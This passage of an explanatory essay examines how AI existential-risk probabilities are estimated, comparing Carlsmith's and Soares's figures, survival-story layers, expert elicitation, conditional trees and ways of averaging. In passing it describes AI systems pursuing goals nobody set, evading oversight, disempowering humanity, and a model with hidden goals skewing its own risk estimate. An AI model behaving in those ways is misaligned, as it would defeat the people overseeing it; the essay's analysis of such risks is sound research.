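Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to his 5%, which implies that his premises hold in about 71% to 83% of the catastrophes he has in mind. In a later discussion he said he didn't think the exceptions, catastrophes in which the premises fail, made up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, the total would be 10%. For the total to reach Soares's estimate of 77%, the premises would have to fail in more than nine out of ten catastrophes.

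### Soares's 77% and Carlsmith's 5%

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, commented on the April 2021 version of Carlsmith's report. He used the three-premise version of the argument, so his estimates and Carlsmith's are for the same claims. Carlsmith's third figure below is implied by his total of about 5%.

| By 2070, given the premises above it | Carlsmith | Soares | Ratio |
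|---|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to deploy. | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
| Dangerous systems, once deployed, cause an existential catastrophe. | about 22% | 95% | 4.3 |
| **Product** | **about 5%** | **77%** | **15** |

The number of stages can't explain the gap, because it is the same in both columns. The two men's expectations about when APS systems would arrive explain little of it. Setting the first premise to 100% and keeping the other 2021 figures raises Carlsmith's total to 7.7% and Soares's to 90%, which only lowers the ratio from 15 to about 12.

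The gap could still come from the method if Carlsmith had shaded all his numbers towards the middle. Halving the doubt in each of his six premises, so that 65% becomes 82.5% and 80% becomes 90%, for example, puts a rough limit on this effect. The product rises from 5% to 29%. This change is large enough to matter to a reader who suspects Carlsmith of excessive caution, but 29% is still well short of 77%. Halving the doubt about premise 3, from 60% to 30%, also goes beyond correcting for modesty and requires a different view of AI.

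Soares does disagree with Carlsmith. He expects very little time between the first sufficiently capable system and the first deployment, and he doesn't think anyone can make such systems safe in that time. He also expects competition and internal pressure to push developers into releasing systems that look dangerous. In one of his scenarios, a team finds that its AI is drawing up plans to kill everyone, retrains it until the plans no longer appear, and carries on. Carlsmith replies that such a blatant discovery would cause a much bigger reaction, though he is less sure about subtler signs. He also expects developers to have years to work with fairly capable systems and learn from them.

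Carlsmith attributes his disagreement with Soares to giving more weight to the hopeful possibilities on many questions at once, including how hard safety is, how suddenly AI improves and how competently people respond. He therefore has real doubts about many premises that Soares puts above 90%, and the doubts add up. An analyst who hedged on every question out of habit would produce the same pattern. Asking for the reason behind each doubt distinguishes the two cases, and Carlsmith usually has one.

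Soares thinks his 77% is a bit too low. He suspects his quick estimates didn't properly allow for the multiple-stage fallacy, and he gives some extra probability to catastrophes that don't fit the three premises.

### What an undivided estimate can hide

Carlsmith accepts that multi-stage arguments can mislead, but he doesn't think the answer is to stop dividing claims. Someone who gives a single probability for the whole story may not notice how many separate things have to be true. In one version of this error, the conjunction fallacy, people judge a detailed story more probable than one of its own parts. This can make an undivided estimate too high, just as excessive caution can make a divided one too low.

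Dividing the claim also lets people see where they disagree. If Soares and Carlsmith had given only their overall estimates of 77% and 5%, nobody could have told whether they differed about dates, engineering or how institutions behave. The table above shows that most of the gap comes from the last two premises.

In his appendix, Carlsmith also tests his own wording by presenting the shorter argument both as a case that the catastrophe will happen and as a case that it won't. The three premises give about 5%, as the six do, which is mildly reassuring. But he already knew the six-premise estimate when he worked out the three-premise one, and it probably influenced him.

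### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, a paper that first appeared in a philosophy journal in 2025, turn the question round. They start from two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Then they ask how either premise could fail. They find four main ways, which they call survival stories:

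- **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight.** People can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

They picture the four as slices of Swiss cheese, a common image in accident research. Each slice has holes, and a disaster has to get through all four. If T, C, A and O stand for the success of each story, and "not T" for the failure of T, the probability of destruction is

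P(not T) × P(not C | not T) × P(not A | not T, not C) × P(not O | not T, not C, not A).

The paper tries several sets of numbers. Each row below gives the probability that a story succeeds if the ones before it have failed.

| Imagined reader | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01% |
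| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 65.6% |

The pessimist thinks each layer is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does, and after four layers their totals differ by a factor of 6,561. For a reader who puts every success between 0.05 and 0.25, destruction has a probability between 32% and 81%. (The paper prints 24% for the lower end, which is the answer for five layers.)

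Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist's row is untenable, and they use a short calculation to show how confident someone must be to reach a low estimate. If the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving humanity, alignment and oversight must succeed more than 75% of the time in the remaining 20% of futures to keep the probability of destruction below 5%, since 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

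None of these totals is comparable with Carlsmith's 5%. His estimate covers the period up to 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years. They also count near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy as failures to survive.

Despite their different framing, both approaches multiply conditional probabilities to reach the bad outcome. Reluctance to assign probabilities as high as 0.99 can therefore lower the estimated probability of that outcome in either approach, and each added stage or layer lowers it further. However, Carlsmith's chain counts futures that nobody has described as safe, while the four layers count them as ending in humanity's destruction. As Vredenburgh (2025) notes in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, debates about AI usually assume that humanity survives, and the survival stories reverse that assumption.

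The two methods therefore err in opposite directions. The philosopher Leonard Dung pointed out that a list of survival stories yields only an upper bound on the risk, because humanity might survive in some way that isn't on the list. More direct arguments, he added, may yield a lower bound. In *AI Survival Stories - Responses to Critics*, Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle, but doubt that they have overestimated by much. They compare the problem to predicting whether a friend will come to a party. You list the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels, and it would be odd if your friend stayed away for a reason not on the list.

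The comparison flatters the method, I think most readers would say, because everyone has seen plenty of people fail to turn up to parties.

There are no observed cases of a civilisation surviving extremely powerful AI against which to check the list of survival stories. Dung also identifies a specific omission, a world with many powerful AI systems in which the aligned ones restrain the others. Cappelen and colleagues are willing to add this as a fifth story. At even odds, it would halve the moderate optimist's risk estimate from 6.25% to about 3.1%, unless it is treated as a form of the existing oversight story, which would leave the total unchanged.

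*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a long list of alternative routes to an outcome can also push an estimate up. Ten independent routes to a disaster, each with a probability of only 0.1, give a 65% chance of at least one (100% minus the 35% from the table of stages).

### Grossi on even odds

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that the moderate optimist's row, which gives every layer even odds, is not a natural starting point for someone who knows nothing. He accepts the formula, which is the chain rule applied to four failures, but objects that the layers depend on one another in ways that even odds ignore. He contrasts the layers with the defences against Covid, where a government's decision to close the border has no effect on whether people wash their hands.

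His main example is oversight. Some methods of oversight would use AI to watch AI, and these work only if the AI doing the watching is aligned. Once alignment has failed, they are useless. Grossi assumes that such methods make up half of the 50% chance he had given to oversight, so only 25% is left, and oversight fails with probability 0.75. The total becomes

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%.

He then divides oversight into three kinds, those that need aligned AI, those that amount to a ban on research, and the rest. Only the last kind is still available by the time the fourth layer matters. Its share is a third of 50%, and the total rises to 10.4%. (Grossi describes the step from 6.25% to 9.4% as an increase of roughly 33%. It is 50%.)

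The numbers are not quite consistent. Grossi also assumes that if AI is aligned, oversight by AI is certain to work. Given that both plateaus have failed, oversight by AI then has the same probability as alignment, 0.5. If it also accounts for half the probability of successful oversight, then oversight as a whole is certain to succeed, and humanity is certain to survive. So ignorance does not imply 9.4% either.

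His broader point still holds. He uses the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to options when there is no reason to prefer one, and he acknowledges that it is controversial. Its result depends on how the analyst lists the options. Two equally ignorant analysts can get different totals if one counts oversight as one option and the other counts it as three, so assigning a stage a probability of 0.5 is a substantive claim about that stage. Grossi also worries about survival stories missing from the list and the side effects of attempting each one, but these concerns are more about omitted outcomes than wording.

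### A test for the effect of wording

Carlsmith's appendix and Dung's two bounds suggest a test for this bias. An analyst can write two chains for the harm, one with few stages and one with many, and two more for its absence. The analyst can then estimate each chain afresh, convert all four results into probabilities of the harm, and compare them.

All four versions must concern the same event, with the same threshold and deadline. In the running example, the event is that A, B and C all happen, and the original chain gives it a probability of 2%. Suppose the analyst now divides each stage in two (all numbers are invented). For A, companies first offer agents that can run critical systems (0.7), and operators then grant them wide permissions (0.6). The two halves of B get 0.6 and 0.5, and the two halves of C get 0.3 and 0.3. The product of the six probabilities is 1.1%.

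Next the analyst asks what would prevent the outcome. Operators might withhold the permissions (0.4). If they grant them, the agents might still keep to the goals they were set (0.5). If the agents don't, the defenders might contain them (0.8). Harm requires all three safeguards to fail, so its probability is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 6%. With two safeguards at each point, and chances of success of 0.2 and 0.3 at A, 0.5 and 0.3 at B, and 0.6 and 0.6 at C, the probability is 3.1%.

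| | Three steps | Six steps |
|---|---|---|
| Stages that lead to the harm | 2% | 1.1% |
| Safeguards that prevent it | 6% | 3.1% |

All four answers are about the same event, so at most one can be right, and someone with consistent beliefs would have given the same answer each time. The highest is a little over five times the lowest, which is a rough measure of how much the wording affects the result.

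Whether the wording matters depends on the highest tolerable risk. If that limit is 0.5%, all four versions give estimates above it, so the wording makes no difference. If the limit is 4%, the wording determines whether the estimate exceeds it, and the analyst shouldn't claim to know which side of the limit the risk is on. The factor of five from wording could account for a good part of the factor of 15 between Soares's and Carlsmith's estimates, but not all of it.

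Finding the stage where the four answers conflict is more useful than averaging them. Here the conflict is at stage C, where the analyst first gave the defenders a 10% chance of failing and later an 80% chance of succeeding, which leaves 10% unaccounted for. Perhaps a 90% chance of success sounded too confident. The analyst now has to choose between the two estimates, and evidence from drills or past incidents may help.

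A narrow spread is weaker evidence than a wide one, because an analyst who remembers the 2% may unintentionally steer the other versions towards it, and all four versions may leave out the same route to harm. Waiting a few weeks between versions helps, but giving each version to a different, randomly chosen group of experts is better because nobody has an earlier answer to match.

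## Getting stage probabilities from experts

Most stages of an AI risk chain have no records to count, so experts have to estimate the probabilities. Someone estimating stage C of the running example must say how likely defenders are to fail in a world where operators have already granted wide permissions and some agents are pursuing goals of their own.

### Asking about a world that has not happened

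An interviewer can ask about a later stage in steps, first presenting the earlier stages as settled facts: "Suppose it is 2032. Operators gave AI agents wide permissions in power grids three years ago, and some agents now pursue goals that nobody set." The expert then describes this world, including what the agents can do, what defences exist and how governments have reacted. Next, the interviewer asks for the lowest and highest plausible probability that nobody contains the agents before they do severe harm. The interviewer asks for a best guess last, because an expert who gives it first may build a narrow range around it.

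The description is there because two experts can read the same condition and imagine different worlds. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked people how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, first without conditions and then supposing that, by 2070, nobody had an AI system that was both generally capable and aligned, meaning that it reliably does what people intend. On average, AI specialists multiplied their estimate by 1.5 under this condition, while skilled generalist forecasters multiplied theirs by 0.8. The researchers suspect that the forecasters took the condition as a sign that nobody had built generally capable AI. The specialists presumably pictured powerful systems that nobody had managed to align. If so, an average of the two groups' answers would mix estimates for different scenarios.

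A condition can also change an estimate in two opposing ways. An early disaster is evidence that AI is dangerous, but it also changes what people do next. The specialists in the study thought extinction about 1.9 times as likely if, by 2030, AI systems had shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections or the internet. This surprised a reader of the online summary, who thought such a scare might push governments to act. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, stressed how few people had answered, and said that in another of its projects a largely overlapping group gave a lower risk of catastrophe if AI had already killed many people or done great damage. A conditional probability has to include both effects, so the interviewer should ask about each.

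The condition should name every earlier stage. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked experts to assume only that the previous step had succeeded. That is enough for a cyberattack in which an attacker who fails at one step never reaches the next. But in the running example, B can happen without A, so "given B" would include some futures where the agents have only narrow permissions and are probably easier to contain.

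One way to catch mistakes is to ask about both sides of the condition. *The promise of conditional forecasting* describes an expert who first puts an outcome at 10%, then considers a related event, and ends up at 13%. Invented inputs that would do this are a 20% chance of the event, a 25% chance of the outcome if it happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't:

0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 10% = 13%

The expert now has to change one of the four numbers. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* points out that the discrepancy shows the event mattered more than the expert had realised.

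Even professional forecasters make such errors. In the survey by McCaslin and colleagues, the forecasters' initial answers often implied that the event and extinction together were more likely than extinction with or without the event. The survey software checked for this and asked them to revise their answers.

### The IDEA protocol

A group of experts can correct some of one another's mistakes, but if they talk before they write anything down, the most senior or most confident of them may decide the answer. Murray and colleagues, in the SaferAI method described earlier, use the IDEA protocol to get around this. The letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

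1. Each expert studies the question and makes a private estimate.
2. The group discusses the estimates and the reasons for them.
3. Each expert makes a second private estimate.
4. The analyst combines the second estimates.

Every estimate has four parts: a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies inside the range. For stage C, an expert might answer "2%, 30%, 10%, and I'm 80% sure". The confidence level is needed because experts may interpret "plausible" differently, with some including nearly every possible value and others only the most likely half. The analyst can then fit a distribution to each answer.

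In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts had to estimate how much AI would help attackers carry out a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. The model needed estimates of ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to give 50 estimates per round, with reasons. Between rounds, the experts met online for a discussion led by superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

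One way to judge how far to trust an expert's stated range is to check whether it widens when their best guess is far from everyone else's. For each expert, Murray and colleagues computed the correlation between the width of the range and the distance of the best guess from the group's average. It ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts' ranges were almost no help in predicting how far they would stray from their colleagues. The group could still be wrong and the outlier right. Some answers were also plainly mistakes. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the value without AI, and another gave identical answers for easy and hard levels of AI capability. An analyst can check the first round for answers like these and raise them in the discussion.

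Reviewers may accept someone else's numbers too readily. Murray and colleagues tested this by sending one security expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, along with the supporting reasons. He objected to all three. The test is easy to run and worth copying, but he was only one person, and his field has plenty of incident reports. A reviewer of stage B would have much less evidence to check a false number against.

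### Conditional trees

Experts have little time, so the analyst wants to ask them about the events that would change the answer most. McCaslin and colleagues ran a study from May 2022 to October 2023 to find such events.

Interviewers spoke with 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Then they brainstormed events that could happen by 2030 and would raise that probability a lot, leaving out anything they thought less than 10% likely. They chose the best one and said what their probability of extinction would be if it happened. They then assumed that event had happened and repeated the process for 2050 and 2070, or for earlier dates if they expected AI to advance faster. The result is a conditional tree, a simple kind of Bayesian network,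 which is a diagram of events and how they affect one another's probabilities. The interviewers forgot to ask how likely each event was, and they recommend that others ask.

The team turned these ideas into 75 forecasting questions, most of them with precise terms. For example, one interviewee had named the arrival of Carlsmith's APS systems as a warning sign, which became the question of whether, by 2030, Carlsmith would say he was at least 90% confident that such a system existed.

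To rank the questions, McCaslin and colleagues measured how much each answer would be expected to teach a forecaster. If U is the final outcome and c is the event in the question, the information value is

P(c) × D[P(U|c), P(U)] + P(not c) × D[P(U|not c), P(U)],

where D measures how far a probability has moved from q to p:

D[p, q] = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

An event scores highly only if it would move the forecast a lot and has a fair chance of happening. The team then divided each score by the highest possible score, the value of learning U itself. The resulting percentage is the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that learning whether the event happens should remove.

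If U is the end of the chain in the running example, its probability is 2%. Learning whether A happens would change that probability to 4% or zero, and would remove 14% of the uncertainty about U on average. Learning whether A and B both happen would change it to 10% or zero, and would remove 34% on average.

Eight superforecasters rated all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. The team used these ratings, among others, to choose questions for a longer survey intended to take about 20 minutes per question. Eleven AI specialists also took part, but each saw only three or six questions. The table gives the average share of uncertainty removed for the most notable questions.

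| Event | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 6.3% | not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| By 2050, developers have to shut down a costly AI that sought power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
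| By 2070, investment in AI is high and safety looks poor | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| By 2070, there is no generally capable, aligned AI | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The superforecasters seem to look for evidence of actual harm, while the specialists care more about whether anyone has solved alignment. The specialists expected to learn much more from the questions for 2050 and later (5.9% on average) than from those for 2030 (0.6%), so the 2030 questions may provide little early warning.

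One person's answer can produce a high average score. The 3.6% in the second row depends on a superforecaster who gave the event a probability of 0.5% and said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Half of that person's estimated extinction risk therefore came from this event, and the question removed 25% of their uncertainty. Without this answer, the average would be about 0.5%. After correction for multiple comparisons, no difference between two questions was statistically significant in either group.

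McCaslin and colleagues also had the superforecasters rate ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. For 2030, the questions from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but with so few people this could have been chance (p = 0.10). The comparison is a little unfair to the sites, whose users choose questions for many reasons besides how informative they are about extinction.

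Seven of the superforecasters then completed the most demanding part, a full tree for four of the events. They gave a probability to each of the 16 possible combinations of outcomes, and a probability of extinction given each combination. Their average risk of extinction was 0.94%. It fell to about 0.3 times that if none of the four events happened, and rose to 10.7 times that, or roughly 10%, if all four did. Even after all four alarming events, their average would be below the specialists' starting average of 17%.

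We can't tell from the study whether that gap comes from expertise, forecasting skill or the choice of participants. The specialists were recruited largely through the researchers' and funders' networks, and nearly all were worried about AI, while all the superforecasters in the survey were sceptical. We also don't know how accurate conditional forecasts are over decades.

The institute has put several of the best questions on Metaculus and Manifold for anyone to answer. From 2030, when the first ones resolve, it could ask the original participants for new estimates and see whether they change their minds as much as they said they would.

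### Averaging by stage or by expert

Suppose that two experts have answered for a chain of two stages. One says 0.9 and 0.9, the other 0.1 and 0.1. (They are invented.) The analyst can average at each stage and then multiply:

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

Or the analyst can multiply each expert's numbers first and then average:

(0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 2 = (0.81 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.41

The 41% is the right answer for an analyst who thinks one of the experts understands the matter but has no idea which. It is like tossing a coin once and believing the chosen expert at both stages. Getting 25% means tossing the coin again at the second stage, which gives weight to a mixed view, 0.9 at one stage and 0.1 at the other, that neither expert holds.

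The stage-by-stage calculation is wrong because it still weights the experts equally after the first stage happens. If that stage happens, Bayes' rule moves the weights from 50–50 to 90–10 in favor of the expert who gave it 0.9 over the one who gave it 0.1. The average for the second stage, given the first, is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Multiplying this by the first stage's average of 0.5 gives 0.41, the same as before.

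Averaging by expert (multiplying each expert's stage probabilities, then averaging the products) gives a higher figure than averaging each stage first when experts who are high on one stage tend to be high on the other. It gives a lower figure if one expert says 0.9 and 0.1 and another says 0.1 and 0.9, because both products are 0.09, while averaging by stage gives 0.25. Averaging by stage can be justified when experts share a view and their answers differ mostly through random error, because the errors partly cancel before the multiplication. It may also be the only choice if different experts answered for different stages.

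Murray and colleagues average by expert. Their simulation picks one expert at random, uses all of that person's numbers to compute the result, and repeats. McCaslin and colleagues, by contrast, averaged the probabilities of the 16 combinations in the tree separately from the probabilities of extinction within them, so the problem of the second coin toss applies there.

### Arithmetic means and geometric means of odds

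The averages so far are arithmetic means, but many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 10% probability is odds of 1 to 9. For two experts, the analyst multiplies their odds, takes the square root, and converts the result back into a probability.

The two methods differ most for small probabilities. If one expert says 0.1% and another says 10%, the arithmetic mean is about 5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives about 1%. Lowering the first estimate from 0.1% to 0.001% would barely change the arithmetic mean. In the main survey by McCaslin and colleagues, the eight superforecasters' average estimate of extinction risk was 0.25%, and about half of that came from one person who said 1%.

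Geometric averaging treats a factor of ten as equally important at either end. It also gives the same result whether the analyst combines the experts' estimates before or after they update on new evidence. Suppose both experts learn something that multiplies their odds by five. The geometric result goes from 1% to 5% in either order, but the arithmetic mean comes to 21% if the analyst combines the estimates before the update and 18% if after. A defender of the arithmetic mean would say that the evidence should also shift weight towards the expert who found it less surprising, as in the two-stage example, and that this removes the discrepancy.

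The main danger of geometric averaging is that one very small estimate can dominate the result. If the cautious expert says one in a million instead of 0.1%, the combined figure falls from 1% to 0.03%, and an answer of zero makes it zero. Few people can tell one in a million from one in ten thousand on a question like stage C. McCaslin and colleagues generally use arithmetic means, and argue that an outlier in a small group may represent a real faction in a larger one.

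The choice of mean interacts with the order of averaging. The last column uses Carlsmith's and Soares's figures for the three-premise argument.

| Method | Two invented experts | Carlsmith and Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean at each stage, then multiply | 25% | 29% |
| Multiply, then arithmetic mean | 41% | 41% |
| Geometric mean of odds at each stage, then multiply | 25% | 41% |
| Multiply, then geometric mean of odds | 17% | 29% |

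When a decision depends on expected harm and the experts hold rival theories, either of which could be right, I think most analysts should multiply each expert's stage probabilities together and then take the arithmetic mean of the totals. The geometric mean of the totals is more attractive when the experts share a theory and differ only in their rough guesses. In both cases, the analyst should also report each expert's total.

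### Language models as stand-ins

The cyber study covers nine kinds of attack and needs thousands of estimates. Nine experts could manage only one of the nine models, so Murray and colleagues tried a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the rest. They gave it five invented personas, each a security expert with a different background, and had it work through the difficulty of each task before estimating anything. Then they compared its answers with the experts' answers on the ransomware model.

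The model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. That is close for a single stage, but if all ten probabilities in a chain were 6% too low, their product would be 46% too low. For quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, the model's estimates were up to 70% lower than the experts'. The experts also estimated that AI would raise the total risk by more than the model did, in some cases by more than ten times as much.

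The model's estimates also reflected uncertainty less well. Human estimates of the total became more spread out as the assumed AI became more capable, which is reasonable for systems nobody had seen yet, but the model's estimates showed no such pattern. The model sometimes estimated that an AI able to solve harder tasks would help attackers less than a weaker one, although the prompt said the stronger AI could also solve all the easier tasks. The estimates from the five personas were closer together than those from the nine people. Murray and colleagues allow that this could be real agreement, but the personas share one model and its training, so their estimates are much more like repeated answers from one expert than answers from five independent experts.

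Agreement with people is a limited test. No existing data link scores on these tasks to real attacks, so the comparison shows only whether the model's answers resemble those of nine volunteers, who may themselves be wrong.

A further objection applies when the subject is AI itself. Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5's score to define the current level of AI capability in one of their two sets of test tasks, then had the same model estimate how much an AI at that level would help criminals. If the model is wrong about what such systems can do, the procedure would not reveal the error, and other models trained on similar text could share it.

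For ransomware, this is mostly a worry about blind spots, some of which a human reviewer can catch, as one did in this study. The problem is more serious at stage B of the running example, where the question is whether AI agents pursue goals that nobody set. A model that had such goals might have a reason to give a low number, and one without them could still be wrong about other systems. Using models from several developers would reduce the first problem only if their faults were unrelated. It is safer to use models to suggest questions and look for inconsistent answers, and to leave the estimate of B to people.

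## Carrying ranges of probability through the chain

If an expert estimates the probability of a step as "between 2% and 30%, most likely 10%", an analyst who multiplies only the best guesses discards the range. Carrying the ranges through to the total takes a little more arithmetic, and the final figure then depends on which summary of the result the analyst reports.

### Eight products worked by hand

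Suppose that the number for each stage of the running example has two equally likely values. A is 0.3 or 0.7, B is 0.1 or 0.7, and C is 0.02 or 0.18. These values are invented, like the rest of the example. The averages are still 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Suppose also that knowing one number would not help the analyst predict the other two. There are then eight equally likely combinations.

| A | B | C | Product |
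|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.06% |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.14% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.42% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.54% |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.98% |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 1.26% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.18 | 3.78% |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.18 | 8.82% |

The mean of the eight products is 2.0%, the same as before, but the median is 0.76%. Six of the products are below the mean, and the largest accounts for 55% of the total of all eight.

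The mean stays at 2% because the sum of the eight products factorises:

(0.3 + 0.7) × (0.1 + 0.7) × (0.02 + 0.18) / 8 = 0.16 / 8 = 0.02

Multiplying out the brackets gives each row of the table once. For any other ranges, the mean of the product is also the product of the means, as long as the numbers vary independently. If the numbers tend to be high together, the mean of the product is higher, as the next section explains.

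The median falls because low values shrink a product by a larger factor than high values raise it. At stage C, the low value is a fifth of the average, while the high value is only 1.8 times it. Geometric means account for this. For the three stages they are about 0.46, 0.26 and 0.06, and their product is 0.73%, close to the median. The arithmetic mean exceeds the geometric mean by a factor of 1.09 at A, 1.51 at B and 1.67 at C, and these factors multiply to 2.75. Each further uncertain stage would therefore widen the gap between the mean and the typical result.

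### Monte Carlo simulation

Real answers have more than two possible values, and listing every combination soon becomes impractical. Monte Carlo simulation replaces the list with random draws:

1. Fit a probability distribution to the answer for each stage.
2. Draw one value at random from each distribution.
3. Multiply the values and record the product.
4. Repeat thousands of times.
5. Report the mean and some percentiles of the recorded products.

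Analysts usually describe uncertainty about a probability with a Beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1. Its height at x is proportional to x^(a−1) × (1−x)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a + b). The analyst chooses a and b to match the expert's best guess and range. For a given mean, a larger a + b makes the curve narrower.

Each two-value stage can be replaced by a beta distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. The parameters (a, b) are then about (2.6, 2.6) for A, (0.67, 1) for B, and (1.3, 11.8) for C. The product has a mean of 2.0% and a median of about 1%, and 90% of its values lie between roughly 0.02% and 7.5%. Changing the shape of the ranges leaves the mean unchanged but moves the median from 0.76% to about 1%, so anyone who reports a median should say which distributions they used.

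Taking more draws makes the estimate of the mean more precise but does not reduce the experts' ignorance. The products in this example have a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points, so the standard error of the mean is about 0.28 points after 100 draws and 0.03 after 10,000.

A more serious mistake is to treat an expert's best guess as a mean. In their cyber study, Murray and colleagues cite evidence that experts tend to report the most likely value, which is the peak of the curve. The Beta curve for stage C peaks at about 2.8%, but its mean is 10%. An expert who held that view might say "about 3%", and an analyst who put that number into the chain would get a total of 0.6% instead of 2%. Fitting the whole curve avoids this mistake.

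Some quantities, such as the damage from one attack, have no natural upper limit. For these, Murray and colleagues use the PERT distribution, a Beta distribution rescaled to run from a lowest value a to a highest value b. Its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where m is the most likely value. If an attack costs at least $1 million, most likely $2 million and at most $30 million (invented figures), the mean is $6.5 million, more than three times the most likely value.

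### Bounds for analysts who distrust the curves

An expert may be willing to give a lowest and a highest value for a probability but have no opinion about which values in between are more likely. Multiplying all the low ends together, and then all the high ends, gives bounds on the probability of the whole chain, which are 0.06% and 8.8% in the running example. These bounds hold however likely the values within each range are and however the three numbers are related. But they show whether the risk is tolerable only if the highest tolerable risk lies outside them. The chain is acceptable if that limit is 10%, but if it is 4%, the risk could be above or below it.

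Interval bounds also widen quickly. The high value is 2.3 times the low one at A, 7 times at B and 9 times at C, so the upper bound on the product is 147 times the lower. When the ends of the ranges are percentiles rather than true limits, it is easy to mistake the product's bounds for the same percentiles. If each low value has a 5% chance of being too high, and these errors are independent, the chance that all three are too high is only 1 in 8,000. Carlsmith's span of about 1% to 40% is likewise wider than his separate ranges justify, unless the same error affects all six premises.

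A probability box assumes more than interval bounds but less than a full simulation. The analyst draws two cumulative curves instead of one, and claims only that the true curve is somewhere between them. Suppose the analyst assumes only that each number is equally likely to be in the lower or upper half of its range, independently of the others. C then has a 50% chance of being between 0.02 and 0.10 and a 50% chance of being between 0.10 and 0.18. There are again eight equally likely combinations, but each now produces an interval. For example, if all three numbers are in their lower halves, the product is between 0.06% and 2%.

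| Method | Claim about each stage | Mean of the product | Chance that the product exceeds 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | Lowest and highest value | 0.06% to 8.8% | 0% to 100% |
| Probability box | Also the chance of each half | 0.6% to 4.6% | 0% to 50% |
| Two equally likely values | Exact distribution | 2.0% | 12.5% |

The 12.5% depends entirely on the claim that each stage takes one of two values. An analyst with no grounds for that claim, or for a particular Beta curve, can say only what the middle row shows, that the chance is no more than a half. If experts disagree about the shape of a range but accept the same box, the box also shows which conclusions hold despite their disagreement.

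### Froolow's 1.6%

In 2022, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, by a health economist who posts as Froolow, applied simulation to a version of Carlsmith's argument. It was entered in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates. The fund estimated a 15% risk of catastrophe if someone invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of what people can.

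Froolow surveyed 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves at least marginally expert. Respondents gave probabilities for six steps, assuming that AGI exists and with no deadline.

| Step, given the ones above it | All | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI. | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy. | 72.8% | 75.6% |
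| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task. | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do great damage. | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe. | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |

The simulation picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why people see no sign of alien civilisations. Froolow's headline figure, the geometric mean of odds across the 5,000 products, was 1.6%. Just over half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Froolow therefore concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is under 3%.

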